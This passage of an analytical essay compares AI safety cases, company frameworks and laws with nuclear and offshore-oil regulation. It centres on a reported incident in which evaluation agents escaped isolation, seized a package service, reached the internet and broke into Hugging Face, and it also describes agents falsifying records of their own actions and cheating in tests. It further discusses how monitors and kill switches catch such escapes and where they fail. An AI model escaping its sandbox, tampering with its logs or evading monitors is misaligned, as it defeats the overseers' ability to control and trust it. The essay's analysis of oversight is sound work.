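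| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the package service | They took it offline, blocked the known routes and restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents found a new way to communicate and reached the internet again | Nobody stopped them until 19–20 July |

Evidence also came from outside OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

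OpenAI's published policies did not require anyone to write the premise down as a claim. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models that reached its highest danger level, "Critical". OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with California and EU rules, and promised to apply it to released models but only "in some cases" to internal ones. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of its staff's coding agents, but not of the agents in these evaluations.

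OpenAI may have internal documents that state the premise more fully. But if the responders in June had been given a sentence such as "agents cannot reach the internet or each other; stop if any agent does", they would have had a reason to stop the run. They might still have carried on, as people did with the Nimrod's open hazards, but somebody would have had to decide to ignore that instruction.

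### OpenAI's safety cases

In August OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring, which covers training and evaluations in which models of a certain ability use tools, and adds about 20% to the computing cost of that activity. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

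OpenAI went further in September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of the kind that had reinforced the agents' cheating. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

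The main claim of a training case is roughly that the run can go ahead without serious harm outside the lab. The argument has three layers: training makes the model less likely to misbehave, the sandbox contains it if it does, and monitors alert staff who can stop it. This is much closer to an assurance case than a count of clean tests is, and unlike the cyber template, it includes an argument about timing. If everyone follows the rules, a pause comes within about an hour of the first concern. In July, the agents took more than a day to get from their test computers into Hugging Face.

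OpenAI has two pieces of evidence that its new monitors raise alerts early enough. When it replayed the July records through them, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This evidence is limited because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its ability to detect such behaviour. The second piece is stronger because it comes from an incident that nobody staged. In September, a model in training used an error in the network settings to reach the live internet, so isolation had failed again. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

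OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, and resumed training without internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central switch that the company has also built. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification, and the model must get permission from the switch before it generates an answer. Staff can stop a job within 35 seconds. If the switch breaks, models get no permission and stop.

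Layers of safeguards add much less protection if a single fault can defeat several of them, as with the two legs of a nuclear justification. Events in July suggest that one such fault could be a model tampering with records of its own actions. METR found that agents had researched how to do this, and had managed small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Both can be true, but a model that escapes its sandbox and alters its logs weakens two layers at once. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can edit them.

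### Who checks OpenAI's argument

OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for each training run, and that each be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. It also proposed that the managers responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to find problems, or to write a case that appears to have none. A committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release, and its chair testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring. OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Its internal process has therefore at least affected when products are released.

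On 16 November OpenAI announced four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the largest training run, and Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to judge its models' aims. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research has the task closest to testing an argument. Six of its staff will spend four months checking four claims: that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it in internal use, and that staff could detect the reasoning behind it.

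These claims are not equally strong. One objection to the second is that models recognise when they are being tested. The third depends on the fourth, because seeing no attempts is weak evidence if the reasoning behind an attempt would go unnoticed. Apollo will publish two reports and list the questions it could not assess, which should show how much of the argument still holds if the fourth claim is weak.

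OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the assessors can't use the company's internal chat system and may speak only to certain people. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment and may not publish results about internal-only models. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the main question raised by the on-call decision of 27 June. Still, thezvi counts the assessments as good work that nobody forced OpenAI to commission, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will also see some of the safety-case documents, which few outsiders have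 seen at a frontier developer.

### Anthropic's risk reports and Google's safety reports

Anthropic and Google also publish arguments, but about different claims:

| | Claim | Argument | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training safety cases | This run can go ahead without serious harm outside the lab | Training, containment and monitoring each reduce the danger | Four groups, within agreed limits |
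| Anthropic's risk reports | The overall risk of catastrophe from its models is low | Tests, audits and monitoring have found no lasting dangerous aim, and safeguards limit what a model with such an aim could do | METR reviewed early reports; the policy provides for outside reviewers in some cases |
| Google's safety reports | The model lacks a dangerous ability, or safeguards deal with it | Scores stay below a warning level set under the dangerous one | Testers whom Google invites, including AISI for Gemini 3 in 2025 |

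Anthropic's method grew out of a 2025 trial report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed parts of the reasoning. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required regular reports on overall risk. The company later raised its estimate to "low", which shows that its conclusion can change with evidence. But "low" is not a measurable rate, so it is hard to say what would prove the claim false. Anthropic told the news site Axios that it had postponed a stage of training to strengthen safety, and Exame reported that it has suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

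Google's argument is mostly an inability argument. For each danger, such as help with cyberattacks, Google defines a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and a lower warning level. Its 2025 framework requires a safety case review before release once a model reaches the dangerous level. The gap between the levels is a sensible margin for tests that underestimate a model, but a model that deliberately did badly could be underestimated by more than that margin. A score below the warning level also doesn't show whether the test environment was secure.

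These arguments differ so much partly because each company chooses its own claim. In late November OpenAI called for common standards that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that the first requirement would be proof that people can monitor the model well enough. For now, the law sets the common minimum.

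### What the laws require

| Rules | When they apply | Documents | Tests | Argument for a stated use | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Technical documentation for regulators, and information for companies that build on the model | Yes, for the models with the greatest risks | No | The European Commission may evaluate a model |
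| EU code of practice for those models | Since 2025, voluntary | A safety framework and a report on each model | Yes | Partly: why the model's risks are acceptable | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A published framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports | Whatever the framework promises | No | None required, but developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
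| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A published framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Whatever the framework promises | No | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar to New York's | Similar to New York's | No | Annual audit from 2028 |
| British nuclear licensing | Since 1965 | A safety case | Whatever the argument needs | Yes | Specialists independent of the authors, and the regulator |

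The American laws cover only a few companies. According to TensorFeed's summary, SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Companies that sign the EU code come closest to writing an assurance case. They must explain in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and what safety margin they have allowed, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions show when the claim should be reassessed, and OpenAI had no such list in June. But the explanation covers the model in general use, whereas the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which take effect later, require technical documentation that starts from an intended purpose.

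Probably none of these AI rules would have made OpenAI defend the isolation of its test environment. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this covers tests like OpenAI's. California requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the July attack injured nobody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, except in evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that exception covers ExploitGym. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, complained to The Indian Express that companies still decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. California's attorney general nevertheless sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports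 that he called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

British nuclear licences close this gap by requiring the operator to justify any experiment on its plant that may affect safety, as well as normal running. Britain published guidance on AI for the nuclear industry in April 2026, but guidance cannot remove a licence condition. An operator that wanted to try an AI system on a reactor's controls would still first have to argue that the trial was safe.

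Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers, which California and New York do not. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls them the first such audits required by any American state. How much they reveal will depend on what auditors check. If auditors only confirm that a developer followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily, just as employers in New York City could use poor hiring tools and still comply with the law. Based on the published wording of OpenAI's framework, an auditor might have had no reason to look at ExploitGym.

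Most of these requirements do little for the medical director. In Europe the maker of the underlying model must tell the letter tool's supplier what the model can and cannot do, and she could ask for a copy of that information. The frontier laws concern catastrophes, and a letter that omits a penicillin allergy falls far below their threshold. Her background trial does depend on a premise similar to OpenAI's, because it is safe only if no draft can leave the test. In her case, someone can confirm this by checking whether the tool has any way to send a letter.

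### Two ways to regulate an oil rig

The United States and Britain have already tried both kinds of rule in offshore oil and gas. Before the Macondo blowout, American inspectors enforced detailed requirements, such as a test of the blowout preventer (a stack of valves that can seal a well) every 14 days. The presidential commission on the spill found that no rule required the pressure test that the crew misread, or explained how to interpret such a test. BP could therefore comply with the regulations without having an agreed way to tell whether the well was sealed.

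After the disaster, the government required operators to run a safety management programme and have it audited. In 2016 the US Chemical Safety Board compared the new rules with those of countries such as Britain and Norway. It found that American operators had to include the required elements in their programmes, but did not have to show that the programmes reduced the risk of a major accident to any particular level. The Board concluded that the reforms still gave companies too little responsibility for reducing risk, and gave the regulator too little power to act before an accident.

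The choice determines whether the company or the regulator has to make its case first. In Britain, the owner of a drilling rig must submit a safety case and may not operate until the regulator accepts it. Someone outside the immediate line of management must also examine the well's design. An entry like BP's, which treated a well-control problem as a medium cost, would have been weak support for a safety case. In American waters, the regulator had to find a breach, and omitting the risk of a blowout from a spreadsheet was not an obvious one.

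SB 53 and the RAISE Act resemble the reformed American rules more than the British ones. Both require a developer to publish a framework, but neither sets a level of risk that the framework must achieve.

The comparison does not prove that the British system prevents more blowouts, which would be difficult to prove. A safety case regime can also leave out a critical part of an operation. In August 2009, eight months before Macondo, a well at Montara off Australia blew out and leaked for more than ten weeks. Australia required safety cases for offshore facilities, but a different authority oversaw well integrity at the time. People who want a safety argument from AI developers would have to decide whether it must cover training and tests as well as products, or they would leave the same kind of gap.

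### The case for asking for documents

Documentation duties have advantages over requiring a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe. An official can check in minutes whether a developer has published a framework, and a court can easily establish that an incident report came four days late. But a regulator who rejects a safety case has to win a dispute about evidence against people who know the system far better. A company also knows exactly what a documentation duty requires, which makes it harder for either side to bargain.

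Judging a developer's argument takes far more work than checking that its report is complete. If five developers each released a model every two months, one person could check in a few weeks that all 30 of the year's reports exist and contain the required headings. Apollo's work at OpenAI will take six people four months, or 24 person-months, and covers only one set of claims. Work on that scale for every release would need 60 people all year. The companies could easily afford this, but it may be hard to find 60 people who can judge such an argument and who neither work for a developer nor hope to.

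Requiring arguments before anyone knows how to make good ones is also risky. OpenAI says that its safety cases are not yet rigorous, and the organisation behind the Nimrod safety case spent years on it and learned nothing. A law that demanded a convincing case today might produce documents that make confident claims about properties nobody can yet verify. Requiring records would at least leave later investigators something to work with. METR could reconstruct the July attack only because OpenAI had kept the agents' messages and transcripts.

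These arguments support starting with documents more strongly than they support stopping there. Every record that could have alerted OpenAI existed by 5 July, but nobody was required to compare it with the premise it contradicted. Lawmakers could ask for this comparison without requiring a full safety case. Developers would list the premises they rely on to prevent serious harm. For each premise, they would give the date and result of the last serious attempt to disprove it, and every event since then that contradicts it.

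Such a list might take a few days to write and an hour to read. A company could leave out an awkward premise, so inspectors would need the power to add it. OpenAI's entry for the isolation of its test environment would have listed three events in six weeks that contradicted it. Without judging the rest of the argument, an inspector could have asked why the evaluations restarted two days after the third event.
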